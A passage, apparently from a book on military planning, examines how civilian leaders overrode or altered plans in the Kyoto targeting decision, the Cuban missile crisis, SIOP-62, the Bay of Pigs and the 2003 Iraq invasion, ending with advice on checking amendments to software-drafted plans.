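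Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, met Groves on the morning of 30 May and ruled Kyoto out then or within a few days. Groves kept lobbying to restore the city to the target list until late July, according to *The City at the Top of the List*, a post on the company blog of MiGFlug. Stimson took the matter to President Truman, who backed him. Wellerstein writes in Restricted Data that this was the only targeting decision in which Truman directly took part. Stimson had feared that the officers would deny a civilian's right to decide "operational" matters, and Wellerstein thinks he was correct.

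Why Stimson cared so much is still unclear. After the war, he explained that Kyoto, although a target of considerable military importance, was the ancient capital and "a shrine of Japanese art and culture". *Henry L. Stimson and His Visits to Kyoto in 1926 and 1929* (Writers in Kyoto, 2025) doubts that this is enough. Another story is that he saved the city because he had spent his honeymoon there. *Henry Stimson didn't go to Kyoto on his honeymoon* (Wellerstein, 2023) rejects that story, though Stimson had certainly visited in the 1920s. His diary for 24 July 1945 gives a political reason. He and Truman agreed that destroying Kyoto might leave the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Soviet Union after the war.

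These explanations are compatible, since a person may have several reasons for a decision and mention the one that suits the audience. The political reason is the most useful for a reviewer, because it identifies what the committee had missed. Kyoto met every requirement on the committee's list, but the list covered only the bomb's effects on the city and on those who heard about it. It did not cover what Japan would be like to govern afterwards, so checking Kyoto against the list more carefully would not have revealed the problem.

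### The city that replaced Kyoto

Stimson's veto changed which people died but probably not how many bombs fell. The final order named Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki. Planners added Nagasaki on 24 or 25 July, about two weeks before an atomic bomb destroyed much of it on 9 August. Nagasaki received very little attention, whereas committees, a general, a secretary of war and a president had considered Kyoto over several months.

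The order also covered more than one attack. According to *Four Days in May*, a study of Stimson's part in the decision, he personally approved the order, which allowed air crews to drop the first bomb as soon after about 3 August as the weather permitted. They could then drop further bombs on the listed cities as soon as the project had them ready, without another order. Truman did not sign this or any other order on the use of the bomb. Stimson, who had fought for weeks over Kyoto, thus approved an order that left the date and target of the second bomb to others.

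The argument over Kyoto may even have made it harder for Truman to understand the rest of the list. To win his case, Stimson contrasted Kyoto, a city of civilians, with Hiroshima, which had a military base. In Restricted Data, Wellerstein argues that Truman took this to mean that Hiroshima was a military installation rather than a city with a base in it. This can't be proved, but Truman wrote in his diary on 25 July that the target would be "a purely military one". A reviewer who rejects the worst of several options should check the next one against its own facts, because the comparison can make it look better than it is.

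### Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet missile bases under construction in Cuba. In their own meeting that day, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, favoured an attack whether or not the missiles were ready to fire, according to Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. They also agreed they would rather do nothing than bomb only the missiles.

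Kennedy met them on 19 October for 45 minutes and secretly taped the conversation. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) contains the transcript. Kennedy began with Berlin, where Western troops held half the city, deep inside communist East Germany. If the United States bombed Cuba, he said, the Soviet Union might take Berlin, and he could respond only with nuclear weapons. He added that the European allies didn't care about Cuba and would blame the Americans for losing Berlin over it.

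The Chiefs had also considered Berlin and reached the opposite conclusion. Curtis LeMay of the Air Force told Kennedy that the Soviet Union would back down if the United States stood firm, and that a blockade was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". Two days earlier, a group of Pentagon strategists had concluded that a Soviet reaction in Berlin would stop short of seizing it, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Kennedy had spoken to the Soviet foreign minister the evening before but had learned little. He differed from the generals mainly in what he most feared losing, and it is still not known who was right about Berlin.

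The officers did not all agree either. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman, had resisted an invasion, while the others wanted one. David Shoup of the Marines repeatedly said that the Soviet Union already aimed far more missiles at the United States from its own territory, and that the United States had not attacked it for that. Kennedy agreed that the missiles in Cuba added to the danger but had not created it.

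Much of the pressure to strike at once came from the false claim that the missiles could soon be hidden. LeMay warned that after a blockade began, they would "disappear into the woods" and nobody would find them again. Naftali and Zelikow point out that the mobile missiles were far too big to move into dense woods with all their equipment, and that American officials took a few more days to realise this. On 21 October, Taylor and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, were still warning Kennedy that the missiles might move to unknown places. If officials had checked on the first day whether the missile trailers could fit on forest tracks, the deadline would have seemed much less urgent.

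### What "90 per cent" meant

At the same meeting on 19 October, Kennedy asked how effective an air strike would be against a missile base. "I think we can guarantee hitting them," LeMay replied. Taylor had already said that no strike was certain to get all of them.

Two days later Kennedy put the question to Walter Sweeney, the general who would command the strike. Teaching American History has published McNamara's record of the meeting as *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). Sweeney planned about 100 flights against the air defences and 250 against the launchers, with six aircraft for each launcher. He was certain the strike would be "successful", but even in the best conditions he didn't expect it to destroy every known missile. Taylor added, "The best we can offer you is to destroy 90% of the known missiles."

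"Known" is the important word. The Americans assumed that there were about 48 missiles on the island and had found about 30 of them. Destroying 90% of those would have removed 27 and left 21:

48 − 0.9 × 30 = 21

The missiles could not be fired without launchers, so the number of surviving launchers also matters. There was equipment for about 40, and 32 of them were far enough along to be included in a strike. At the same rate, the aircraft would have destroyed about 29 and left 11. Not all of those 11 were finished, and the CIA thought that only 8 to 12 missiles could be fired at the time. Even so, a strike that was considered successful could have left several American cities within range of a missile whose crew had just been bombed.

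People who were in the room even recorded the 90% differently. McCone (1962), in *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, wrote that a strike could give no absolute assurance that all the missiles were destroyed, and that McNamara and Taylor "indicated a 90 per cent probability". McCone ran the CIA and had arrived 15 or 20 minutes late. A reader of his memo could easily think that there was a 90% chance of destroying everything. If each of the 30 known missiles had a 90% chance of being hit, and the chances were independent, the chance of hitting all 30 would be

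0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

The strike also sounds more effective in a participant's account that Time published much later, in which Sweeney says that there "might be one or two or five left". That fits the missiles the Americans had found, three of which would have survived, but it leaves out the 18 they hadn't found.

Sweeney's answer carries extra weight because he wanted to carry out the strike and recommended it for the next morning, yet still wouldn't promise what the president needed. Taylor had told the Chiefs on 19 October that Kennedy and his advisers were already leaning towards a blockade, so Sweeney's answer alone probably didn't decide the matter. JFK: The Last Speech's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (2026) records McNamara arguing on 20 October that a blockade would cause the least trouble with allies, avoid a surprise attack and be less likely to provoke a response that led to general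 war. Kennedy himself raised the main objection, that more missiles would become ready while the ships waited.

Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October but kept the air strike available, and told the forces to be ready for it from that morning. The services also got orders to cut the preparation time for an invasion from seven days to five, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*. Taylor told his colleagues that a "Pearl Harbor complex" had affected the White House, and that there would be no air strike for now, "but it is in the offing". On 27 October the Chiefs again recommended bombing and invasion. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey.

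### What Washington didn't know

Sweeney, Taylor and McNamara had all told Kennedy that an air strike would inevitably lead to an invasion, but none of them knew what an invading army would have met.

Soviet records show that almost 43,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba (National Security Archive, 2013). Even in February 1963, American officials thought that 17,000 remained after 5,000 or 6,000 had left (State Department, *Report prepared for the Executive Committee, February 5*). Their estimates imply a peak of about 23,000, roughly half the real number.

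The Soviet force also had 98 tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for use in battle. Eighty were warheads for cruise missiles, twelve were warheads for Luna rockets and six were bombs for aircraft. American analysts had seen a Luna launcher in photographs from 25 October and knew that it could fire a nuclear warhead. They mistook the cruise missiles for ordinary coastal defence weapons, although some stood 15 miles from the American base at Guantánamo. On 28 October the official evaluation, the State Department's *Supplement 8 to Joint Evaluation* (1962), still reported "no direct knowledge" of nuclear warheads in Cuba, though it called it prudent to assume that some were there. McNamara and other former officials learned about the tactical weapons at a conference in Havana in January 1992.

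In his memorandum to Kennedy of 2 November 1962, Taylor called the invasion plan "adequate and feasible" and estimated about 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days, as long as nobody used nuclear weapons. If somebody did, he wrote, there was "no experience factor" from which to estimate the losses. Taylor stated this potentially fatal assumption openly, but a hurried reader would remember "adequate and feasible" and the casualty figure, both of which depended on a condition that nobody had confirmed.

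Historians disagree about whether Soviet officers would have fired. A draft order of 8 September 1962 let the commander in Cuba use tactical nuclear weapons if the Americans attacked and he lost contact with Moscow, but the Soviet defence minister never signed it. One of the operation's planners said in 1992 that commanders had received the same permission orally. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that Khrushchev withdrew the permission after Kennedy's speech, and on 27 October Moscow banned any use without its orders. The National Security Archive concludes that the troops would most definitely have used the weapons against a landing. That seems too confident, given the ban. But the officers had the weapons and could fire them, and they might have disobeyed the ban once American troops were ashore and they had lost radio contact with Moscow.

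These discoveries make Kennedy's choice look wiser than it could have looked to him, since he didn't know about the weapons either. The blockade also carried a danger that Washington didn't know about, because the Soviet submarines had nuclear torpedoes. On 27 October American ships were dropping practice depth charges to force the submarines to the surface. The captain of one submarine, B-59, believed he was under attack and came close to using a nuclear torpedo, according to National Security Archive (2022).

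### What a reviewer can use

**The reviewer should ask what success the planner will guarantee.** Words like "successful" and "feasible" can mean different things to the speaker and the listener. The reviewer should get a number, and find out what it is a percentage of and what happens if the rest goes wrong. If the brigade's staff say that the march to the port has a 90% chance of success, the colonel should ask whether they expect nine in ten vehicles to arrive or see a one in ten chance that none will. A tool with a 97% success rate needs the same questions. For Kennedy, the remaining 10% mattered more than the 90%, because a single surviving missile could destroy a city.

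**Someone else should check a claim that something can or can't be done.** In 1914 the only judge of whether the German army could turn east was Moltke, who would have had to abandon his own plan. A ten-minute talk with the officers who ran the railways might have produced a better answer than either Moltke's refusal or the Kaiser's fantasy. In 1962 LeMay was ready to guarantee hits, but the general who would have had to deliver them was not, so it helps to ask the person who will do the work. Checking can make a secret harder to keep. Kennedy worried constantly that the story would reach the newspapers, and every extra adviser made that more likely. But an engineer can say how wide a missile trailer is without hearing the rest of the plan.

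Commanders should **keep a second plan ready**, with the preparations made in advance. Kennedy could choose a blockade because the Navy could start one within days, while the Kaiser had no alternative ready. Planning software can make this preparation look easier than it is. It can draft an eastern deployment or an inland route in seconds, but people still have to move the fuel and brief the drivers. If the brigade's colonel wants to be able to choose at the junction, tankers have to be within reach of both roads before the column leaves.

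Kyoto also illustrates a risk that follows a successful override. The person who won the argument is tired and relieved, and the replacement plan goes through. Leaders need to ask the same questions about the replacement as they did about the original, including how many times the approval allows someone to act.

### Why these cases prove less than they seem to

These stories are well known because of how they ended. If Grey's offer had been real and the German army had spent August in Poland, the Kaiser's conversation with Moltke might be little known today. If the captain of B-59 had fired his nuclear torpedo, historians might cite the blockade as a standard example of a president who ignored his generals.

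The problem affects any collection of famous cases. Suppose leaders override 40 plans, which helps 20 times and does harm 20 times. Writers describe ten of the helpful overrides, because they make good lessons, but only two of the harmful ones, because the leaders didn't publicize them. A reader of all twelve accounts will find that overriding the experts worked 83% of the time, when the true rate was 50%. Hardly anyone writes about the most common case, in which a leader approved a sound plan and it worked.

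Judging whether an override was right requires guessing what would have happened if the US had launched an air strike on Cuba in 1962, or if the German army had turned east in 1914. The records are also imperfect. Kennedy's tapes are unusually good, but they have gaps where the speakers are inaudible. We know about Moltke's exchange with the Kaiser largely through Moltke's own account, and about Groves's meeting with Stimson through Groves's later recollections, and both men had reasons to tell the story their own way.

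The cases show that a plan can meet every requirement its planners set and still serve the wrong purpose, and that an expert can truthfully say there is no alternative after discarding it the year before. Three cases are enough to show that these things can happen, and both lessons suggest questions that take a minute to ask. But three cases are too few to show how often a commander should overrule the staff, and anyone who quotes Kennedy as a reason to reject a particular plan should have to say what is wrong with that plan.

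## When leaders changed a plan: the nuclear war plan, the Bay of Pigs and Iraq 2003

A leader who refuses a plan keeps the situation as it was, but one who changes part of it gets a new plan that nobody has checked as a whole. Suppose the brigade's tanks are to refuel 100 km along the inland road to the port. They then have 360 km left to drive, and a full tank lasts about 400. The colonel moves the halt back to the 50 km mark to keep the tankers out of a village. Because the change is about the village, nobody thinks to check the fuel. The tanks now have 410 km to drive after the halt, and some of them will run out of fuel before they reach the port.

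Three American plans show how far the effects of changing a plan can spread. Civilian leaders tried to add choices to a nuclear war plan that had almost none, moved a landing in Cuba to a different beach, and cut the force that invaded Iraq. They had reasons for each change, but the trouble usually came from other parts of the plan that depended on what they had changed.

### A nuclear plan with sixteen options

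Until 1960, several American commands planned their own nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union and China, often on the same targets. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted a single plan, prepared in advance "for automatic execution to the maximum extent possible". President Eisenhower agreed in August 1960 and insisted that all the services strike simultaneously. Burr (2004) tells this story from declassified papers in *The Creation of SIOP-62*. SIOP stands for Single Integrated Operational Plan, and 62 for the fiscal year.

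A staff in Omaha wrote the plan in about four months, and it took effect in April 1961. The staff's director, General Thomas Power, also led Strategic Air Command, which operated the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. A full first strike would have sent more than 3,200 nuclear weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. If only the forces on constant alert had launched, they would have sent 1,706 weapons. A historian found in Navy files on the plan an estimate that the full strike would kill 285 million people.

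*New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) reports that SIOP-62 had 16 options, which varied only with the warning time. They ranged from launching the alert force at once to giving commanders 28 hours to launch everything. No option let a president fight the Soviet Union without also attacking China. General Shoup of the Marines objected that the plan had a single target list for all the communist countries, whether or not they were at war with the United States.

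A president couldn't simply cross China off the target list in a crisis, because the parts of the plan depended too heavily on one another. The list included air defences that bombers had to destroy to reach other targets, so deleting one of those sites could prevent the aircraft that followed from getting through. Timing sheets set out when each bomber and missile would arrive, partly to stop American weapons from destroying one another.

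### Kistiakowsky's objection

George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, reviewed the nuclear war plan in late 1960. He thought the planners had followed their instructions faithfully but that the instructions were flawed. They required very high levels of damage but counted only damage from the blast, not from heat or fallout. By that standard, destroying a city like Nagasaki would take three 80-kiloton weapons, although one 22-kiloton bomb had wrecked Nagasaki in 1945.

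A small rise in the required damage can add a great many bombs. Suppose each bomb has a 65% chance of arriving and doing the damage required. Two bombs then give

1 − 0.35² ≈ 88%

and three give about 96%. A planner who must reach 85% needs two bombs for each target, and one who must reach 90% needs three. Across 1,000 targets, those five percentage points add 1,000 bombs, each with its own route, timing and fallout. The 65% is invented, but the Omaha staff did have to meet 90% requirements, and the full strike used about three weapons per target.

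Eisenhower said that the first report he received on the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but he left office without changing the plan. On his last day in office, his defence secretary, Thomas Gates, asked the Joint Chiefs to assess Kistiakowsky's critique. The Chiefs asked Power, the plan's director, to re-examine the methods, and one of his studies amounted to a refutation of Kistiakowsky, according to the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The representatives of the Atlantic and Pacific commands on Power's staff sided with Kistiakowsky. They wrote that the plan "in all ways inflates and exaggerates" the targets that needed attacking. Their dissent had little effect because Power was reviewing his own plan.

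Power's headquarters had won the job partly because of its computers, which the Air Force said gave it a clear advantage. A Navy investigation in October 1960 found that the computers did less than 5% of the targeting work. The Navy was a rival and wanted to find fault, but its report describes step by step how people did most of the work by hand, which made every revision slow.

### Kennedy's briefing and the options added later

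General Lyman Lemnitzer, who had succeeded Twining, briefed President Kennedy on the plan in September 1961. He defended it as a "well-planned and coordinated attack" that was well designed to meet its objectives. It was, but Kistiakowsky's complaint was that the objectives themselves had produced the excess. Kennedy reportedly told his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, "And we call ourselves the human race." The remark may come from a different briefing, by a committee that studied the effects of nuclear war, according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs*.

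The new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already asked for a plan with controlled responses and pauses for negotiation. His team called SIOP-62 a "spasm" plan. The Joint Chiefs answered in April 1961 that the plan McNamara wanted wouldn't be feasible before the mid-1960s and that trying it immediately "could gravely weaken" deterrence. They had serious arguments. A complicated plan takes longer to carry out, and the United States might have only minutes. Military targets lay among civilian ones. Commanders could hold back any part of the force except the alert force, which made up about two-thirds of the total. A president who wanted to pause and negotiate would also need weapons, sensors and telephone lines that survived the first exchange, and in 1961 he couldn't count on any of them surviving.

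A government study in December 1961 supported the Chiefs. It found that in 1963 the United States would have far too few bombers and missiles for a controlled response. McNamara's analysts recalculated the study's requirements and found a surplus. They had assigned many of the urban and industrial targets to missiles in protected sites rather than to the vulnerable bombers the study had used, which meant 10 to 15% less damage to those targets. The claim that options were impossible therefore depended on which weapons were assigned to which targets, and it took a second group of people with the data to show that.

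SIOP-63 took effect in August 1962, after eight months of work. It made attacks on nuclear forces, other military forces and cities three separate tasks, and combined those tasks into five attack options. Planners could also withhold some forces or targets, which in theory allowed about 4,000 courses of action. The first options were meant to spare cities, in the hope that the Soviet Union would spare American ones. The Omaha staff pointed out that nobody could know whether it would, and that the communications needed to control a selective attack would probably not survive.

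The new plan was still enormously destructive. It assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area, and one insider later called the options "five choices for massive retaliation". McNamara had changed which targets a president could choose but largely kept the demand for near-certain destruction, so each option was still excessive. In June 1964 the destruction requirement for the most important nuclear targets was 95%, according to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018). Presidents did not get truly limited options until the late 1970s and early 1980s.

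### A beach with mountains behind it

The Bay of Pigs plan had far fewer parts, so it is easier to see what each change removed. In early 1961 the CIA was training about 1,000 Cuban exiles, later 1,400, to invade Cuba and start an uprising against Fidel Castro. Its planners spent four months studying the coast and chose Trinidad, a town of 18,000 people on the south side of the island. Colonel Jack Hawkins, the Marine who led the CIA's military planning for the operation, gives their reasons in *Record of Paramilitary Action Against the Castro Government of Cuba* (1961). The town might supply volunteers, and the exiles could cut the few roads and bridges that led to it. If beaten, they could retreat to the Escambray Mountains directly behind the town, where there were already 600 to 1,000 anti-Castro guerrillas.

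The Joint Chiefs assessed this plan in February. Their *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, published by the State Department, gives another reason why the mountains mattered. When Joint Staff officers first heard an outline of the plan, they thought that Castro could surround the exiles and that the United States would then have to rescue them openly to protect its prestige. The detailed plan included an escape route into the mountains. If the exiles could reach them, the invasion would not have failed completely. The Chiefs' conclusion that the plan would not necessarily need American forces therefore depended on the retreat.

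They also gave the plan a "fair chance of ultimate success". General David Gray led the evaluation. His superior suggested the word "fair" to describe the plan's prospects, then asked for something more exact, and Gray put the odds at 30 in favour and 70 against. But the paper that went to McNamara contained only the word. According to the official history, McNamara very likely didn't realise that "fair" meant the plan would probably fail. In March, Kennedy asked Admiral Arleigh Burke of the Navy about the revised plan's chances, and Burke said about 50%.

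### What each change removed

On 11 March Kennedy said he was willing to go ahead, but not with a plan that "would put us in so openly". He wanted a quiet landing, preferably at night. Officials also decided that the exiles must capture an airfield that could handle their B-26 bombers, so that Washington could claim the air attacks came from inside Cuba. The strip at Trinidad was too short. Hawkins's staff had about three days to find another site, and concluded that the only suitable airfields the exiles could hope to hold were in the Zapata swamps, 80 miles to the west, by the Bay of Pigs.

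| Change | Reason for it | What depended on the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Landing at night, with ships gone by dawn | To look less like an invasion | Time to unload in daylight on an unfamiliar coast |
| Zapata in place of Trinidad | An airfield that B-26s could use | The retreat to the mountains, the nearby guerrillas and a town of possible volunteers |
| A first air strike by eight bombers, two days early | To pass as an attack by defecting Cuban pilots | Surprise for the main strike |
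| No air strike on the morning of the landing | The story about defectors was falling apart | The ships, and the ammunition on them |

The Chiefs approved an assessment of the new sites on 15 March. The official history says they had a 20-minute briefing first, while a witness told the later inquiry that they spent about an hour on the question. They rated Zapata the best of three alternatives but wrote that none was as good as Trinidad. McNamara misread this as a preference for Zapata. In the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, which covers one session of the inquiry, a participant admits that "there was no plan—only concepts" when the Chiefs gave their view. A witness also doubts that anyone told Kennedy at the next day's meeting that the Chiefs still preferred Trinidad.

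Kennedy apparently believed that the exiles could still become guerrillas if the landing failed, and so did Lemnitzer, the country's most senior officer. On 19 April, with the exiles trapped on the beach, Lemnitzer told the president "that this was the time for this outfit to go guerrilla". Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, answered that they weren't prepared for it. They had lost their retreat five weeks earlier, when the landing site changed.

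The air strikes went wrong in a similar way. The Joint Chiefs had opposed any attack before the day of the landing, because it would be indecisive and would warn Castro. They were relying on one big strike on the morning of the landing. For political reasons, the final plan added an early raid on 15 April, which definitely destroyed five aircraft. Hawkins puts the number of fighters and bombers that Castro could fly at no more than 15 to 18, so Castro may have had as many as 13 left. On 16 April Rusk recommended calling off further strikes, including the one planned for the landing, until the exiles held an airfield in Cuba, and Kennedy agreed without anyone consulting the Chiefs.

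The next morning reefs delayed the landing craft, and the ships were still offshore after daybreak. Castro's aircraft sank the ship that carried the brigade's whole reserve of ammunition. Two days later the brigade's commander radioed that his men were out of ammunition and fighting on the beach.

The government already had a comparison of the plan with and without air support. In March the Chiefs had given a version of the Trinidad plan without air strikes a "small chance of ultimate success". In January Hawkins had recommended abandoning the operation if policy didn't allow adequate air support. Rusk offered to let Bissell and a colleague put their objections to the president, but they declined. Members of the inquiry agreed afterwards that Kennedy would not have cancelled the strike if he had understood how much depended on it.

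Kennedy had also kept the right to call off the whole operation until 24 hours before the landing. He cancelled the strike after that deadline, when the ships were about to arrive. Removing part of the plan was especially risky by then because he could no longer easily call off the rest.

The Trinidad plan might have failed too. Gray put the odds at 70 to 30 against it, even with the mountains and the air strikes. The Chiefs thought Castro's army could eventually crush any beachhead unless many Cubans rose up or more troops arrived. Retreating to the mountains was also a less reliable option than it appeared, because the CIA had stopped guerrilla training for all but 60 of the men in November. The changes probably made a likely failure nearly certain. Kennedy's wish to hide the American role was a legitimate political aim, even if much of the operation was already common knowledge. Hawkins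 argued that if political limits rule out the military steps a plan needs, the government should drop the plan, and the Bay of Pigs is strong evidence for that rule.

### Iraq and the deployment list

In November 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, and General Tommy Franks reviewed OPLAN 1003, the plan for invading Iraq. Hammond, Dean and Delts write in *All According to Plan* (2025) that it had changed little since the 1991 war over Kuwait. Planners had updated it in 1998, but its assumptions and strategy were still out of date. It called for roughly 400,000 troops or more, which Rumsfeld thought was far too many against an Iraqi army that had shrunk and deteriorated for a decade. Over the next year he pressed Franks towards a force less than half that size.

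Rumsfeld also distrusted the deployment list. Approving the whole list would have started moving hundreds of thousands of people and signalled that war was certain while diplomats were still at work in the United Nations. He had the commanders request forces in smaller batches, which he examined and approved one at a time. This gave him control over timing but separated units that depended on each other. A tank battalion that arrives before its fuel trucks can't go far, and reservists who run a port need notice before they leave their jobs. When someone approves the battalion this week and the trucks next month, the staff has to find and fix each mismatch by hand.

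The invasion itself went quickly. It began on 20 March 2003, and American troops were in the centre of Baghdad on 9 April. Then looters stripped ministries and hospitals, and there were too few soldiers to guard them, the weapons depots and the borders. General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, had told the Senate in February that holding Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers". Rumsfeld's deputy called that "wildly off the mark". A common but disputed rule of thumb asks for 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 inhabitants. For 25 million Iraqis, that comes to

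25,000,000 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 500,000

The invaders had at most about a third of that. The Pentagon had lowered its estimate of the troops needed to defeat the Iraqi army, but the number needed to keep order afterwards depended on the size of the population, which hadn't changed.

Rumsfeld's defenders have a reasonable case. A smaller force could start sooner and move faster, and it took most of the southern oilfields before the Iraqis could destroy them. Building up 400,000 troops would have taken months and given the Iraqi government time to prepare. Franks accepted the final plan, and Rumsfeld maintained that his commanders got the troops they asked for. His defenders also argue that a bigger occupation force might have provoked more resistance, and that dissolving the Iraqi army in May 2003 did more harm than the lack of extra divisions, because it removed the soldiers who were supposed to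 help keep order.

The last point is the strongest, though it also shows how much the smaller force depended on Iraqi soldiers and police staying at their posts. When the police deserted and the occupation authority disbanded the army, the case for a small force needed to be reconsidered, but the Pentagon had already cancelled the deployment of another division in April. The speed of the victory supports Rumsfeld's judgment only about the invasion. The shortage of troops in the following months suggests that he was wrong about the occupation.

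### Keeping a plan current

Rumsfeld sensibly concluded from OPLAN 1003 that nobody should find out during a crisis that a plan is years out of date. He ordered an overhaul of planning known as Adaptive Planning, which led to a study in 2004 and official roadmaps in 2005 and 2008. Its central idea was the "living plan". Staff would recheck the plan's assumptions and data at regular intervals and correct whatever had changed, instead of rewriting the whole plan every few years.

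The arithmetic favours frequent checks. Suppose a plan rests on 20 assumptions, and each has a 1% chance of becoming false in any month. After three years the chance that all 20 still hold is

0.99⁷²⁰ ≈ 0.07%

and about six of them will be false. A staff that checks every month has only an 18% chance of finding anything wrong, and it will usually be one assumption, which the staff can trace through the plan in an afternoon. Six false assumptions at once are much harder to repair, because correcting one may alter the answer to another.

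To make this work, the staff has to write down who checks each assumption, how often, and which parts of the plan would change if it proved false. Rechecking everything at the same interval would waste effort, because the depth of a harbour changes slowly while an ally's willingness to let the force use it can change overnight.

Hammond and his co-authors say that the initiative "has yet to truly take flight". They write that a major plan still takes 24 to 36 months to develop and is kept in word-processor files and PDFs that somebody has to copy into other systems. They want a shared digital platform with live data. All three work on an Army project that builds planning software, so they have an interest in this diagnosis. Their main example is OPLAN 1003, which took 16 months "to update and execute", and they blame the old files for much of that time. But sixteen months from November 2001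 is March 2003, when the war began, so the figure includes the diplomacy, the arguments about troop numbers and the time to ship an army to Kuwait, little of which better software would have shortened.

Live data is also a danger because it can change a plan after a commander has approved it. The plan approved on Monday may be a different plan by Thursday. However often software updates the figures, a person still has to see when a new figure undermines the decision, and approve the plan again.

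### When should civilians intervene?

These quarrels belong to an old argument about how closely civilian leaders should supervise military planning. Samuel Huntington, in *The Soldier and the State* (1957), held that civilians should set the aims and leave professional officers alone to work out the means. He thought officers with a field of their own would stay out of politics and become better at their work. Eliot Cohen disagreed in *Supreme Command* (2002), arguing that the best wartime leaders, such as Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, questioned their generals constantly and in detail. Cohen calls this an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly and the civilian has the last word. Peter Feaver, in *Armed Servants* (2003), bases his argument on authority instead of expertise. He argues that civilians have "a right to be wrong" because voters can remove politicians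 but not generals, so officers should advise honestly and then carry out the decision, even a bad one.

The table sets the three views against the six historical cases. (The Kaiser was a monarch and not a civilian, but he stood in the same relation to his planners.)

| Case | Huntington: leave the means to officers | Cohen: keep asking questions | Feaver: civilians decide, officers advise |
|---|---|---|---|
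| Germany, 1914 | Would have spared the Kaiser a mistake that day, but autonomy had let Moltke drop the other plan | The Kaiser asked years too late | The Kaiser could decide, but Moltke told him there was nothing to decide |
| Kyoto, 1945 | Groves's choice of target might have stood | Stimson asked about Kyoto and hardly at all about Nagasaki | Groves argued for weeks, then complied |
| Cuba, 1962 | Kennedy could choose the blockade as a matter of policy | Questions exposed how much the air strike would miss | The Chiefs disagreed and obeyed |
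| SIOP-62 | Autonomy produced a plan that frightened a president who had been a general | Years of questions added options and left the overkill | McNamara could order options, though the planners doubted them |
| Bay of Pigs | The strongest case for leaving the details alone | Kennedy asked how the landing would look, and too little about what each change removed | Kennedy could change the plan, but the 30% estimate never reached him |
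| Iraq, 2003 | Supports leaving the deployment list to the staff | Rumsfeld questioned the invasion hard and the occupation much less | Rumsfeld had the right to cut the force, wisely or not |

Huntington's view depends on a clear distinction between aims and means, but in most of these cases the two are hard to separate. Kennedy moved the Bay of Pigs landing to hide the American role, so a seemingly military choice of beach served a political aim. Huntington's rule also requires the military professionals to agree with each other. On SIOP-62, the Army and the Navy shared many of Kistiakowsky's doubts, so a civilian who deferred to the military still had to choose which part of it to believe.

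Cohen's view fits Cuba in 1962 best. Rumsfeld is the hardest case for it, because he questioned his generals persistently. Cohen might reply that real dialogue requires listening to the answers, which a leader who has already settled on a small force doesn't do. That reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any failure can then be blamed on the wrong kind of questioning.

Feaver argues that civilian leaders should decide because they have the right to be wrong, and in a democracy that is probably correct. But his argument doesn't help a leader work out what to decide. It is more useful as a standard for advisers, because a civilian who makes the final decision needs to know the odds. The staff who turned 30% into "fair" did Kennedy more harm than an open argument would have.

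Drawing on all three cases, the best rule for approving a change seems to be that leaders may alter any part of a plan, including the technical parts, but the staff should first show them what else the change affects. In 1961 this was often impractical, because revising the nuclear plan took eight months and Hawkins had three days to revise the Bay of Pigs plan. A planning tool can recalculate the timetable and fuel needs in minutes, which may be a better use of its speed than drafting more plans.

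### Amending a machine-made plan

Someone writes one sentence saying what will change and another saying why. The reason matters because there may be an easier way to achieve the same aim. The staff then tells the tool to keep everything else fixed unless the change makes that impossible. A language model asked to move one halt may also rewrite three other paragraphs, so an ordinary comparison program should mark every difference between the two versions.

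A program that searches for the best plan has a similar fault. If it starts afresh, it may reshuffle the whole column to save ten minutes, after the battalions have spent the afternoon learning the old order. The designer can discourage this by charging for each difference:

choose x to minimise f(x) + λ × d(x, x₀)

Here f(x) is the time the new plan takes, x₀ is the plan already approved, and d counts the instructions that differ between them. λ is the number of minutes that each changed instruction must save to justify the change. With λ at one minute, a new plan that takes ten minutes less but changes 40 instructions scores worse than the old one.

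**The staff should recompute every part of the plan that depends on the change.** To do this, they need a list, made when they first approved the plan, of what each part relies on. They start with the parts that rely directly on what changed, then check the parts that rely on those, and continue until nothing else changes. The list has to include judgments as well as numbers. At the Bay of Pigs, the belief that American forces might not have to intervene depended on having mountains nearby, so planners should have stopped relying on it when the landing site moved away from them. A change can also invalidate legal advice, odds of success and promises to allies. Whoever gave the original judgment should say whether it still holds.

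Whoever approves a change should first compare the old plan with the new one. Suppose division headquarters calls a brigade at 16:00 to say the government would like its column to leave at 20:00 instead of 18:00, because a town on the first stretch of road is holding a festival. The staff recalculates the march at 30 km/h and puts the results for both plans side by side.

| Item | Approved plan | With the delay |
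|---|---|---|
| Departure | 18:00 | 20:00 |
| Leading vehicles reach the junction | 21:00 | 23:00 |
| Latest time for the neighbouring state's consent | 21:00 | 23:00 |
| Arrival by the coast road | 07:20, three hours in hand | 09:20, one hour in hand |
| Arrival by the inland road | 09:20, one hour in hand | 11:20, one hour late |
| Can the brigade arrive on time without the neighbour's consent? | Yes | No |

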